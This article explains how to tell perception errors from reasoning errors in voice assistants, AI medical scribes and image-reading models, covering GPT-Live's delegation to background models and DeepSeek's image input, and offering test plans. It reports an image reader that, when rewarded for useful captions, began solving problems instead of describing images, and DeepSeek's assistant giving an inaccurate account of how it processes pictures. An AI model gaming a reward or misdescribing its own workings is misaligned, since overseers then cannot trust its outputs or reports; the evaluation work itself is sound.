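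These studies suggest a way to examine a single error in a native speech model. The tester can type the same words, ask the model in a new session to describe the speaker's voice, and then type the words together with a correct description of the voice. If the model describes the voice correctly but still acts wrongly when given the typed description, the problem is in its decision. If it acts correctly only with the typed description, it probably failed to detect the tone or to use it. Asking about the voice may draw the model's attention to a tone it had missed, so a correct description does not prove that it registered the tone the first time.

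### Spoken and typed reasoning

Voice products often do much worse than text models on hard questions even when they receive every word correctly. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA), adapted 2,931 questions from existing text tests so that a synthetic voice could ask them. On 115 competition mathematics problems from VERA, GPT-5 scored 74.8% with typed questions and GPT-realtime scored 6.1% with spoken ones.

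The 69-point gap is the difference between two products, and speech may account for little of it. GPT-4o, an older text model, solved 10.4% of the same problems in typed form. If GPT-realtime's language ability is closer to GPT-4o's than to GPT-5's, most of the gap comes from its weaker language ability. Lin and colleagues chose the most accurate text models as their reference and acknowledge that their comparison cannot isolate the effect of speech.

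The researchers came closer with a cascade called LiveAnswer, in which GPT-5 does the reasoning and a smaller Llama model turns its work into a spoken reply. LiveAnswer solved 59.1% of the mathematics problems, 15.7 percentage points fewer than GPT-5 with text. The researchers attribute most of this loss to the Llama model, which sometimes contradicted the reasoning it was meant to report. They would need to run the same cascade on gold transcripts to separate the Llama model's errors from the speech recogniser's. On long-document questions that required exact wording, LiveAnswer scored 0.2% and GPT-5 scored 80.8%. Testers of such systems should also save the core model's answer before another model rephrases it.

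The scores have since risen quickly. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave text and voice systems the same 278 customer-service tasks. GPT-5 completed 85% in text. The voice systems completed 31–51% over a clear line and 26–38% when the researchers added noise, accents and interruptions. The drop between the two voice conditions is easier to interpret than the drop from text to voice because the model stayed the same. xAI's system fell 13 points under the harder conditions, from 51% to 38%. The 34-point gap between GPT-5 and xAI's system over a clear line combines the effect of speech with the difference between models.

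According to *𝜏-voice*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the test, an xAI voice model that reasons before answering had the best voice score in April 2026, at 67%. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, had scored 54%. Sierra considers a comparison with cascades the cleanest way to separate the effect of voice from that of the model, but it had not yet published one.

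The effect of reasoning is clearest when only the reasoning effort changes. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 correctly answered 96.6% of a set of spoken reasoning questions at high reasoning effort and 71.8% at minimal effort. The recordings and the model were the same, so the drop of almost 25 points came from less reasoning. High effort also increased the delay before the reply from 1.12 to 2.33 seconds. GPT-Live handles this trade-off between accuracy and speed by passing hard questions to another model.

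### Text that nobody said

Recognisers sometimes add words that are not in the recording. These errors are easy to mistake for reasoning errors because the transcript reads smoothly and the core model may respond to it sensibly. A 2024 study of Whisper, summarised in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, found explicit harm in 38% of the invented passages, including violence, sexual innuendo and stereotypes. Whisper was more likely to invent text when nobody was speaking or when the speech was unclear.

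Later studies still found the problem. In *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*, the researchers used Whisper's large-v3 model with software meant to reduce such errors. The transcripts were usually accurate, but some contained repetitions such as "the boy the boy the boy the boy", or speech the recogniser had detected in background chatter. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* reports insertions by both Whisper and a specialised dental product. It also describes a transcript with "upper left canine" where the dentist said "upper right canine". This kind of error is harder to notice than an absurd word because the sentence still looks correct.

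AI scribes, which turn medical conversations into notes, add a second stage that can introduce text with no basis in the conversation. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* separated the two stages by giving a language model three versions of the same 327 samples. An automatic measure then estimated how much of each note was unsupported.

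| Source of the transcript | Average share of unsupported content | Notes with at least one unsupported item |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.35% | 8.56% |
| Recogniser trained further for the task | 2.51% | 7.95% |
| Same task, recogniser without that training | 8.98% | 20.00% |

The language model added unsupported content to notes even when a person had written the transcript. The untrained recogniser almost quadrupled the amount compared with human transcripts, while the trained one made no clear difference. A hospital using the untrained recogniser could therefore greatly reduce unsupported content by improving it, but about one note in twelve would still contain an unsupported item even with perfect transcripts.

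A good transcript does not guarantee a good note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated transcripts and notes separately for six products. One had an excellent transcript but only a good note, while two others had good transcripts and excellent notes. A transcript can also have the right words but assign them to the wrong speaker. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, count these errors separately from words that the transcript omits, replaces or adds. If a patient's husband says "I take warfarin" and the transcript gives the line to the patient, a language model could summarise the transcript faithfully and still put a dangerous error in the record.

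Reports of harm often describe only the finished document. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. The letter alone cannot show whether the speech recogniser transcribed a phrase wrongly or the language model misinterpreted or invented one.

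SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) recounts an example with the same uncertainty, from Fox and colleagues' test of three commercial scribes. A clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and the note recorded the splint as applied. The language model misunderstood the change of mind if the transcript contained it, but if the recogniser left it out, the language model summarised what it received. The consultation was a test scenario. If such a scenario is scripted, the script can serve as the gold transcript, so a tester can check both stages without keeping recordings of real patients.

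## Voice assistants that pass hard questions to another model

When someone asks ChatGPT Voice a hard question, the front-end model, GPT-Live, may produce the answer together with a stronger language model in the background. A wrong answer can come from either model or from what passes between them. OpenAI still offers two older voice modes, so "ChatGPT's voice mode" can mean any of three designs.

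### ChatGPT's three voice designs

The oldest design, now called Standard, is a cascade of separate models. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, is a single audio model that cannot start replying until the user has finished speaking.

A second, very small model, the turn detector, judged when the user had finished. Uberti and Malkani explain that a detector that guessed too soon cut the user off, while one that waited too long delayed the reply. A short pause or background noise could trigger it. If the person at the bus stop says "Does the ten-forty run on" and pauses to look at the timetable, the audio model might receive only half the question and answer poorly because of the detector's mistake.

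GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it listens and speaks at the same time. Many times a second it selects whether to talk, wait, interrupt or call a tool, so it needs no separate detector. If it cuts someone off, the error comes from GPT-Live itself. It is also the first of the three designs to pass hard questions to another model.

A newer design did not always come with a newer language model. Advanced Voice Mode probably still ran on a model from the GPT-4o generation in 2026, as Willison inferred from its knowledge cutoff. OpenAI demonstrated the older Standard mode with GPT-5.5 Instant when it announced GPT-Live. A user who moved from Standard to Advanced for smoother conversation may therefore have got worse answers to hard questions.

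GPT-Live came in two sizes, and paying users could choose how much reasoning they wanted. The choice changed the model in the background:

| Setting in July 2026 | Front-end model | Background model |
|---|---|---|
| Free plan | GPT-Live-1 mini | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Paid plan, Instant | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Paid plan, Medium | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-5.5 Thinking, medium effort |
| Paid plan, High | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-5.5 Thinking, high effort |

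### The path of a delegated question

Uberti and Malkani describe how ChatGPT handles a question that GPT-Live does not answer alone:

1. When the voice session starts, ChatGPT's server also opens a session with the background model and has it process the initial context of the conversation. The background model is then ready before anyone asks it anything.
2. The user's speech goes straight to GPT-Live, which either replies or delegates.
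3. A delegated question travels on a separate path. The background model reasons about it and may search the web, while GPT-Live keeps the conversation going.
4. The result returns to GPT-Live, which works it into what it is saying.
5. The background session stays open for the next question.

GPT-Live can fill a short wait with talk but not a long one, so the engineers also adjusted the background model's reasoning effort, output limits and tool use to return results sooner. They do not give the settings. GPT-5.5 may therefore reason less, or answer more briefly, for a voice user than for someone typing in ChatGPT.

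The server also makes a written record of the conversation. ChatGPT's chat window and some of its analytics and safety systems still rely on separate messages from the user and the assistant, but in a full-duplex conversation the two may talk at once. The server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out whose turn it is. The newest message's words, timing and attributed speaker can change as more speech arrives. If the assistant says "mm hmm" while the user is talking, the server may leave it out of the record.

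The chat window shows the provisional text, while the analytics system waits for the final version. The text on screen may therefore differ from what the background model received.

Errors that look like bad reasoning can also come from how the system handles long conversations and photos. When a conversation grows too long for GPT-Live, the server shortens the earlier context and switches to a fresh copy of the model without an audible break, so a detail from the start of a long call may be lost. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, the developers' page for the model, lists image input as unsupported, yet ChatGPT Voice accepts images. If the version in the app has the same limit, another model reads the photo of the bus timetable, and noticing or missing the red line should not be attributed to GPT-Live.

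### What the GPQA score measures

On GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% at high effort and Advanced Voice Mode scored 45.3%. The Decoder and DeepLearning.AI's *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* both report these figures, which come from OpenAI's tests. Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

As a product claim, the comparison is fair. Someone who asked ChatGPT Voice a hard science question in August got a much better answer than in June. But the older score came from one audio model and the newer one from a pair, so the gain of 38.9 points does not measure progress in voice models. Two more scores would divide it. Let F be GPT-Live-1's score without delegation:

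84.2 − 45.3 = (F − 45.3) + (84.2 − F)

The first bracket is the improvement from the new front-end model, and the second is the improvement from delegation. The other missing score, B, is GPT-5.5's score when someone types the same questions to it with the same settings. B − 84.2 is the number of points lost by asking by voice through a front end. If F were 55 and B were 90, the new voice model would have added 9.7 points and delegation 29.2, and asking by voice through the front end would have lost 5.8.

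OpenAI published neither score with the launch, and its September announcement for developers added new benchmarks but not these two. GPT-5.5's general GPQA result would be only a rough substitute for B, because OpenAI tuned the background model for speed. OpenAI does seem to have some of the evidence. It skipped one set of risk tests because it said the GPT-Live models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking "across several intelligence evaluations", but it gave no scores. Delegation therefore probably contributes a lot.

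BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, is easier to interpret. GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2% at high effort, while Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.7%. According to OpenAI, the GPT-Live models had broad access to tools at launch only through the models they delegate to. Without delegation, GPT-Live-1 would probably also have scored close to zero, so nearly all of the gain comes from GPT-5.5 and its search tool.

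GPT-Live-1 mini scored 31.6% on BrowseComp, 43.6 points below the larger GPT-Live-1. This gap doesn't measure the difference between the voice models alone, because the background models also differed: mini used GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-Live-1 used GPT-5.5 Thinking. Comparing mini with GPT-Live-1 on its Instant setting would isolate the effect of the voice model, because both use GPT-5.5 Instant. Comparing GPT-Live-1's Instant and High settings would isolate the effect of the background model.

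OpenAI's human ratings are probably better evidence about the front end. After matched conversations of five to ten minutes, raters preferred GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% and 69.2% of the time, respectively. The gap between the two versions is much smaller than on BrowseComp, which suggests that raters responded mainly to timing and manner rather than to the quality of the research behind the answers.

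### How the system card divides responsibility

GPT-4o, which OpenAI assessed in 2024, was a single model that did the listening, reasoning and speaking. Its system card covered voice risks, such as imitating someone's voice, and rated the model's dangerous capabilities as low for cybersecurity and biological threats and medium for persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers a front end that passes its hardest work to another model, and it treats safety behaviour, dangerous capabilities and safeguards differently.

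OpenAI tested safety behaviour with delegation switched on, as in the product. One set of tests used real audio from users who had agreed to share it, and another used synthetic speech written to probe difficult cases. Higher scores are better:

| Category | Advanced Voice Mode, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
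| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Results on the real prompts overstate the improvement because OpenAI built that set around cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not yet responded ideally. Almost any other model would look better on questions chosen for one model's failures. The drop on emotional reliance was not statistically significant.

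These scores measure GPT-Live and GPT-5.5 together. When a request for illegal help gets a better response, GPT-Live may have refused it, or may have passed it to GPT-5.5, which refused. OpenAI does not report how often GPT-Live delegated in each category. A lonely person making small talk may never trigger a delegation, in which case GPT-5.5's safety training would not affect the reply.

OpenAI assessed the front end for dangerous capabilities without the model it delegates to. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for abilities that could lead to severe harm, and a model rated "High" needs strong safeguards. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group found that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly count as High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement "when operating without delegation", although users get the models with delegation.

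OpenAI relies on the safeguards of whichever model does the delegated work. It adds monitors that can steer or interrupt a reply, or end the call, and it can act against users who repeatedly try to misuse the product. In July, OpenAI also argued that the front end could do little cybersecurity harm because it had few tools and could not run code, and promised to reassess before adding more tools. By August 3, less than four weeks later, ChatGPT Voice could control a user's computer and coordinate agents in the desktop app. The background models may do that work, but anyone citing the July argument should check that it still fits the product.

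### Errors that neither model makes alone

For capabilities, the gap in the ruling is smaller than it looks. A front end that mostly talks is unlikely to make the pair much more dangerous than GPT-5.5 already is when people use it by typing. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5 in a separate card, which is the better guide to the most a determined user could achieve.

The argument about safeguards is weaker, because the background model can respond only to what it receives. Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, documents this handoff for developers who connect GPT-Live to their own background model. GPT-Live signals that it is handing over but doesn't write a request. Pipecat then sends the background model the transcript since the last handover, and the background model infers what the user wants. GPT-Live later relays the result in its own words. ChatGPT's internal handoff may differ.

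In a system like this, GPT-Live cannot turn a dangerous request into an innocent one by rephrasing it, but the transcript can still be wrong. Suppose a caller asks whether it is safe to take fifty milligrams of a medicine and the transcript has "fifteen". The background model correctly answers that fifteen is a normal dose. GPT-Live then tells the caller that the dose is fine, which is dangerous advice even though each model responded reasonably to its input.

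The front end can also introduce errors when it relays the answer. The background model might write that a medicine is safe unless the patient has kidney disease, and the front end might leave out the exception to keep its reply short. In Lin and colleagues' LiveAnswer, the smaller model that turned GPT-5's work into speech sometimes contradicted that work. LiveAnswer was a different, less integrated system, so GPT-Live may do this much less often.

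The front end may also fail to pass a question on. When GPT-Live answers by itself, the answer doesn't benefit from the background model's knowledge or safety training, and the user may not notice the difference.

OpenAI's safety tests would catch some of these errors, since they score the final response with delegation on. But they mainly cover harmful content and conduct, so a wrong dose or a lost exception would count only if it fell into one of the tested categories. The tests therefore don't measure how accurate the combined system is on ordinary questions.

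### Choosing the background model through the API

In September 2026 OpenAI let other companies build on GPT-Live-1. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that developers choose the background model. They might use two GPT-6 models, Luna for bookings and Astra for complaints that need more thought, or they might connect a model from another company. If they connect another company's model, the delegated work has only the safeguards that company and the developer provide, and the assurances in the July card no longer apply to that part of the system.

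Developers can connect the models in two ways. In Responses delegation, OpenAI runs the background model and passes context and results between it and GPT-Live. In client delegation, the developer's application runs the background model, supplies the context and selects which results to return to GPT-Live. An error in a client-delegation product may therefore come from the developer's software. In both modes, OpenAI makes the application responsible for permissions and for asking the user to confirm actions.

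The September benchmarks are easier to attribute than the July ones because OpenAI identified the background model for each test in its notes. GPT-Live-1 ranked first on Tau3, a test of spoken customer service, with Astra at medium effort as the background model. For a test of tool use from hesitant, self-correcting speech, the background model was Terra at low effort. Each result therefore measures GPT-Live-1 combined with a different background model.

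GPT-Live-1 also scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, a turn-based OpenAI voice model, on Full Duplex Bench. That test covers pauses, interruptions and turn-taking, which the front end controls, so most of the improvement can be attributed to GPT-Live-1 itself.

OpenAI has since replaced the front end with GPT-Live-1.1, which has powered voice for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers since October 15, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放*, 2026). Developers got access on November 19, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports (*OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*, 2026). OpenAI says the new version recognises letters and digits more reliably and follows instructions better. A product that switches to it could therefore answer more questions about bus times and booking codes correctly, even with the same background model.

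GPT-Live-1.1 has a separate system card, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. The scores in the July card are for GPT-Live-1 and the models behind it at the time, and should be labeled that way. The same applies to the 84.2% on GPQA, since OpenAI planned from the start to replace GPT-5.5 as newer models appeared.

### Google and Anthropic

OpenAI gives the voice model and the background model separate names, while Google makes the boundary harder to see. In July 2026 Android Authority wrote that Gemini Live, the voice mode in Google's app, could not yet delegate tasks to other models as GPT-Live does. Google has since offered developers, under a single model name, the version of Gemini 3.8 Live that reasons in the background, but the consumer app may not use it. Test results for that version should be attributed to the product as sold, "Gemini 3.8 Live with background reasoning".

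Anthropic introduced a voice mode for its Claude apps in May 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the default language model. To attribute an ability, a tester would need to know the language model, how speech reached it, and what produced the voice. The 2025 default is too old to identify the model behind a test in late 2026. For both companies, test results support claims only about the product, not about a particular model within it.

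### A test plan for delegated answers

A developer using the API can measure F and B directly by preparing each question as both a recording and text, then testing the front end alone, the background model alone, and both together. The results below are invented.

| Run | How to do it | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Front end alone | Play the recordings; instruct GPT-Live to answer everything itself | 100 |
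| Background model alone | Type the questions, with the same model, effort, instructions and tools | 180 |
| Both together | Play the recordings with delegation working normally | 156 |

If the tester leaves out the delegation setting in the first run, OpenAI's API selects client delegation, so delegation stays on. GPT-Live may then delegate a question and wait for an answer that no application will send. The tester should check the log of this run and count separately any question that GPT-Live tried to delegate.

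Delegation raised the score by 56, from 100 to 156, but the pair still got 24 fewer right than the background model did from text. To explain the shortfall, the tester needs to know which questions GPT-Live delegated. A server connected to the session can receive the transcripts and a record of each delegation, as OpenAI's guide to server controls explains. In Responses delegation, it can also receive the events from the background model. Suppose the log divides the questions like this:

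| | Questions | Right from the background model alone | Right from both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live delegated | 150 | 138 | 132 |
| GPT-Live answered itself | 50 | 42 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 180 | 156 |

Eighteen of the 24 lost answers are on questions that GPT-Live answered itself instead of delegating. Improving the handoff would not recover these, so the developer should first instruct GPT-Live to delegate more often. That would probably recover about 16 of the 18, since the handoff loses a few of the answers that pass through it. Delegating everything would make easy questions slower and more expensive to answer.

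The other six lost answers are on delegated questions, and the background model's saved replies can help locate the losses. If 135 of its 150 replies were right during the voice run, compared with 138 from text, the pair lost a net three answers before or during the background model's work, perhaps because of a wrong transcript, missing context or random variation. It lost the other three between the written reply and the spoken one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

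Client delegation allows a more direct test of relaying. The tester replaces the background model with a script that returns prepared, correct answers, and checks whether GPT-Live speaks them accurately. The answers should contain details that are easy to lose, such as "The 22:40 does not run on Saturdays, except on December 26." If GPT-Live says only that the bus does not run on Saturdays, the front end dropped the exception, because no background model was involved. To test the other direction, the tester can save exactly what the application received at each handover and have a person judge whether it contains enough to answer the question.

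For each delegated question, the log should keep:

- the recording of the user and of the spoken reply
- the delegation's ID, which OpenAI's API supplies in client delegation, and the times when it began and ended
- the text that the background model received
- the background model's name, reasoning effort and tool calls
- its full answer, and the part of the answer that the application returned to GPT-Live

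Abandoned delegations need a separate label. By default, Pipecat abandons a delegation after 120 seconds and reports to GPT-Live that the work could not be completed. The front end produces whatever the user hears next, so it would be wrong to count that response as the background model's mistake.

Testers of the ChatGPT app have no such log, but they can play the same recorded questions on the Instant and High settings. At launch, the two settings used the same front end with different background models, so a higher score on High would be evidence that the background model contributed. An equal score would be ambiguous, because GPT-Live might not have delegated the questions or the extra reasoning might not have helped.

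Testers can also ask about events after the front-end model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI lists July 31, 2025 as the cutoff for GPT-Live-1, so if the assistant correctly reports a hard-to-guess sports result from that September, the answer probably came from the background model or a search. The tester should first confirm which version is running, since a newer front end may have a later cutoff. Neither method shows whether a particular question was delegated, so a report based on them should describe the share of delegated answers as an estimate.

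## Telling what was seen from what was reasoned in image understanding

If the assistant at the bus stop gives the wrong answer about the 22:40, perhaps no part of the product detected the red line, or perhaps the core model had that information and drew the wrong conclusion. To tell which happened, a tester needs to know the form in which the photo reached the core model: extracted text, a description or an image. In the DeepSeek assistant, made by the Chinese company of the same name, that form changed more than once in less than two years.

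### From text extraction to image input at DeepSeek

When DeepSeek (2025) launched its phone app in January 2025, it listed "File upload & text extraction" among the main features. Users could upload pictures, but the language models behind the app accepted only text. In *Doesn't support images for the Deepseek model*, a forum thread for the code editor Cursor, contributors concluded that the app ran OCR on each picture and passed the resulting text to the language model. One suggested uploading a picture with no lettering, which would produce a reply such as "no text extracted". A student who photographed a printed physics problem could still get an excellent solution, because OCR recovered the words and a strong language model solved the problem.

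In the medical image study by Asiri and colleagues, DeepSeek made 42 correct diagnoses from images alone. If its website was still only extracting text in September 2025, those diagnoses came from lettering in the images, file names or guesses. That is a lot to get right from such clues, so the website may have had an undisclosed image reader.

TechNode's *DeepSeek begins limited testing of vision mode* (2026) dates the first public test of a separate image mode to April 29, 2026. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek rolls out image recognition feature ahead of V4.1 update* reported in early May that the mode had reached all users. But 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek识图模式上线 ，但认不出来自家老板梁文锋* (2026) reports that the DeepSeek researcher Chen Xiaokang announced the official launch on June 18, when the app still labelled the feature as an internal test. Anyone citing a test from those weeks should check which mode the tester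 selected, since a photo uploaded in another mode may still have gone through text extraction.

DeepSeek gave developers image input in August. The Star's *DeepSeek unveils test model to rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026) describes the new model as an experimental version of the text-only V4 Flash, and DeepSeek confirmed that it accepted images through the API. According to DeepSeek's description, reproduced in Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, the company added visual modules to the V4-Flash design and trained it further. The published code includes a vision encoder and an "aligner", so the model was an encoder joined to a language model.

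On September 10, less than three weeks after releasing the experimental model, DeepSeek (2026) replaced it with V4.1-Flash, which it describes as having native visual understanding. The same day, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek快速、专家、识图模式合并升级，V4.1 Flash最快今日发布* (2026), the app merged its fast, expert and image modes into one that activates vision whenever it detects an image. DeepSeek also redirected API requests for the old text-only V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash. A tester who requested V4-Flash as a control without vision would therefore have received a model that could process images.

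### How to detect text extraction

The quickest check is to show the assistant a picture without text. If it correctly describes a dog on a beach, it is using more than OCR. A stricter test uses two pictures with identical text. The tester could put a red dot beside the 22:10 on one copy of the timetable and beside the 22:40 on another, then ask which time has the dot. Plain OCR gives the core model the same text for both copies, so the model can only guess. With two options, the chance of guessing correctly on all ten of ten such pictures is about one in 1,000.

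A dot is better than a crossing-out because a line through the digits may cause the OCR to drop or garble that time, and the core model could use the gap as a clue. Asking about colour is also better than asking about position, because some OCR systems preserve page layout. A correct answer rules out plain text extraction but does not show that the core model received the image, since an image reader could have written "red dot beside 22:40" in a caption.

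DeepSeek's API can send a picture to the same model by each of these routes, so a tester can compare the model's answers about one photo of the timetable. According to DeepSeek's *Files API*, uploading a picture for "text recognition" gives the model only the text in it. Another setting passes on text and figures together, and an ordinary image upload supplies the picture itself.

The number of input tokens is another clue where an API reports it. DeepSeek's *Vision*, a guide for developers, explains that the number of tokens for an image depends on its dimensions. Same-sized photos of a blank wall and a newspaper page should therefore use the same number. If the system extracted text instead, the newspaper photo would normally use far more.

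Asking the assistant how it processes pictures is much less reliable. In June 2026, reporters for 红星新闻's *尴尬了！DeepSeek把梁文锋认成张一鸣，记者实测识图功能并不太稳定* (2026) tried DeepSeek's new image mode. It offered names for people in portraits, mistaking its company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, for Zhang Yiming of ByteDance. It then told the reporters that it used OCR, could not see faces or objects, and could report only that a portrait contained no text. Yet text extraction is unlikely to have produced those names, or its answer a few days earlier, when it had identified a duck leg in a photo as roast quail. The assistant was probably repeating a description of the older system.

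Other results from the reporters show how reading and reasoning can be mistaken for each other. DeepSeek correctly identified Yu Minhong, the founder of the education company New Oriental, in a screenshot from a New Oriental meeting. It may have recognised his face or inferred his name from the words in the picture. In another image, it misread the last character of a delivery company's name and then concluded that the picture contained a typo. The error began with the misread character, though someone who saw only the explanation might blame bad reasoning.

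Recognition can also fail because the model lacks knowledge. CnTechPost reported that the image mode's knowledge ended in 2025 and that it often misidentified the newest electronic products. Asking the model to describe a device's shape, buttons and ports tests what it can see separately from whether it knows the device's name. Each picture should also have its own chat, because the reporters found that after DeepSeek wrongly named one man as Chen Tianshi, it gave the same name to a different man in the next photo.

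### Replacing the picture with a caption

To measure seeing and reasoning separately, researchers can have one model describe an image and another answer a question about it from the description. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, using ViRL39K, a collection of about 39,000 questions about images. They kept the same reasoner, a text-only DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, and varied the size of the Qwen2.5-VL model that wrote the descriptions.

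| Size of captioning model (parameters) | Correct answers from the text-only reasoner |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 66.1% |
| 7 billion | 70.4% |
| 32 billion | 75.1% |
| 72 billion | 75.3% |

The better captions added 9.2 points without any change to the reasoner. Increasing the captioning model from 32 to 72 billion parameters added only 0.2 points. Perhaps the smaller model's captions already included nearly everything useful, or perhaps the reasoner could not solve the remaining quarter of the questions even from a perfect caption. Testing the reasoner with gold captions would distinguish these explanations.

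The experiment also has no score for the reasoner given only the question. Many mathematics problems state most of their facts in words. If the reasoner could answer 50% of the questions without a caption, the best captions added about 25 points, but if it could answer 70%, they added about five. The result shows that a text-only model can answer many questions about images from captions, but not how much of the 75% score depends on the images.

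Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, included a control with no information from the picture. Their method, called RAPID, joins an image reader to a separate text-only reasoner. They tested six versions of what the reader passes on:

- nothing
- an ordinary caption
- a caption written with the question in view
- the reader's own attempt at a solution
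- an ordinary caption and an attempted solution
- a question-aware caption and an attempted solution

Before any extra training, ordinary captions worked better than captions written with the question in mind. The best combination was an ordinary caption with an attempted solution. With Qwen3-8B as the reasoner, this combination scored about 7 points higher on average than the image-reading model alone on seven tests of mathematics, science and logic.

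The researchers then trained the reader in two ways. One rewarded it for solving problems, and the other for writing captions from which a separate reasoner reached the right answer. These systems used question-aware captions and attempted solutions. MathVista and MathVision, two of the seven tests, consist of mathematics questions with pictures.

| System | MathVista | MathVision | Average of seven tests |
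|---|---|---|---|
| Image reader alone (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 70.3 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Reader passes text to Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 40.4 | 47.5 |
| Reader also trained to solve problems | 72.7 | 43.2 | 50.5 |
| Reader also trained to write useful captions | 76.1 | 43.7 | 53.2 |

Adding the separate reasoner raised the MathVision score by 14.6 points but left MathVista almost unchanged. Training the reader to write better captions did the opposite, adding 3.4 points on MathVista and only 0.5 on MathVision. For this reader, weak reasoning apparently limited the MathVision score, while MathVista depended more on what the reader reported. An average over the seven tests would have hidden this difference. The absolute scores are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same seven tests to choose which stage of training to keep.

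Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, applied a similar comparison to individual questions. They had a language model write questions that could be answered from detailed captions of photos. They gave each question to a vision-language model twice, once with the photo and once with the caption. They kept only the questions that the model answered wrongly from the photo and correctly from the caption, which suggests that the model could handle the question but had failed to get the information from the photo. They used two models of different sizes to make the selection more reliable.

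This is a good way to find failures of seeing, but it misses some. The questions came from the captions, so they covered only details the caption writers thought worth mentioning. A random change between the two answers could also put a question in the wrong group, so a tester using this method on a few questions should ask each version more than once.

### Estimates of how often models misread the image

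Tu and colleagues attributed 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista to perception, including misread curves and misidentified shapes. Wu and colleagues attributed 86.9% of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on three visual mathematics datasets to perception. The higher percentage does not show that the newer model has worse vision, because the questions differed and a model that makes fewer reasoning errors can have a larger share of perception errors even if its vision has improved.

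Wu and colleagues had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, look for misperceptions in the written reasoning. A misreading normally comes before the calculation that uses it, so a judge looking for the source of an error may attribute it to perception even when the later reasoning was also faulty. Their training results suggest that reasoning matters too. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on written and visual reasoning problems raised its score by 10.2 points on part of the mathematics test MathVerse and by 6.0 on another test, WeMath. A separate stage of perception training added only about 1.2 and 1.4 points to these gains. The visual reasoning problems may also have improved the model's vision, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of the two skills.

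### What a question-aware caption gives away

An ordinary caption of the bus timetable might be "a printed timetable with some red pen marks". If the captioning model is given the user's question about the 22:40 bus on Saturday, it might write "the 22:40 in the Saturday column has a red line through it". Selecting that detail from dozens of others is already part of answering the question. The captioning model might go further and write "someone has cancelled the 22:40, so there is no bus at that time", in which case the reasoner only has to repeat the answer.

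Tu and colleagues' captioning model receives both the image and the question, and they want its captions to contain enough visual information to answer the question. This makes their scores harder to interpret, because a larger captioning model probably sees better but is also better at choosing relevant facts and solving problems. Some of the 9.2-point gain may therefore come from reasoning the captioning model did before the text-only reasoner received anything.

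Gou and colleagues found that when they rewarded the image reader for captions that led to correct answers, it began to solve the problems instead of describing the images. To prevent this, they reduced the reward whenever a correct answer came from text that contained no real caption. With this penalty, the share of outputs containing captions stayed above 95% for the first 150 training steps, whereas it fell rapidly without the penalty.

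The penalty changed the final average by one point, from 52.2 to 53.2. A tester who looked only at accuracy would hardly have noticed that many of the reader's outputs were no longer captions, so the text itself needs checking. A strong reasoner can also make up for a poor description. When Gou and colleagues trained the reader with a stronger reasoner, the captions became shorter and the final score was lower. They suspect that the stronger model could succeed without some details, so the reader learned to leave them out.

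Captions written before the question is chosen avoid most of this leakage, though they may omit the detail needed for the answer. If the model must see the question before writing the caption, the tester can ask for visible facts only and have a person remove any conclusions. The tester can also have the model caption the same picture for two different questions, then swap the captions. If the score falls sharply, much of the caption's value came from the model seeing the question. The tester usually has to read the captions to tell whether the model selected the right details or worked out the answer.

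### Scores with the image withheld

A high score on an image test is evidence of visual skill only to the extent that the score falls without the images. For example, in describing its August model, DeepSeek reported scores for the text-only V4-Flash on two tests of agents that work with both images and text. V4-Flash ignored the images.

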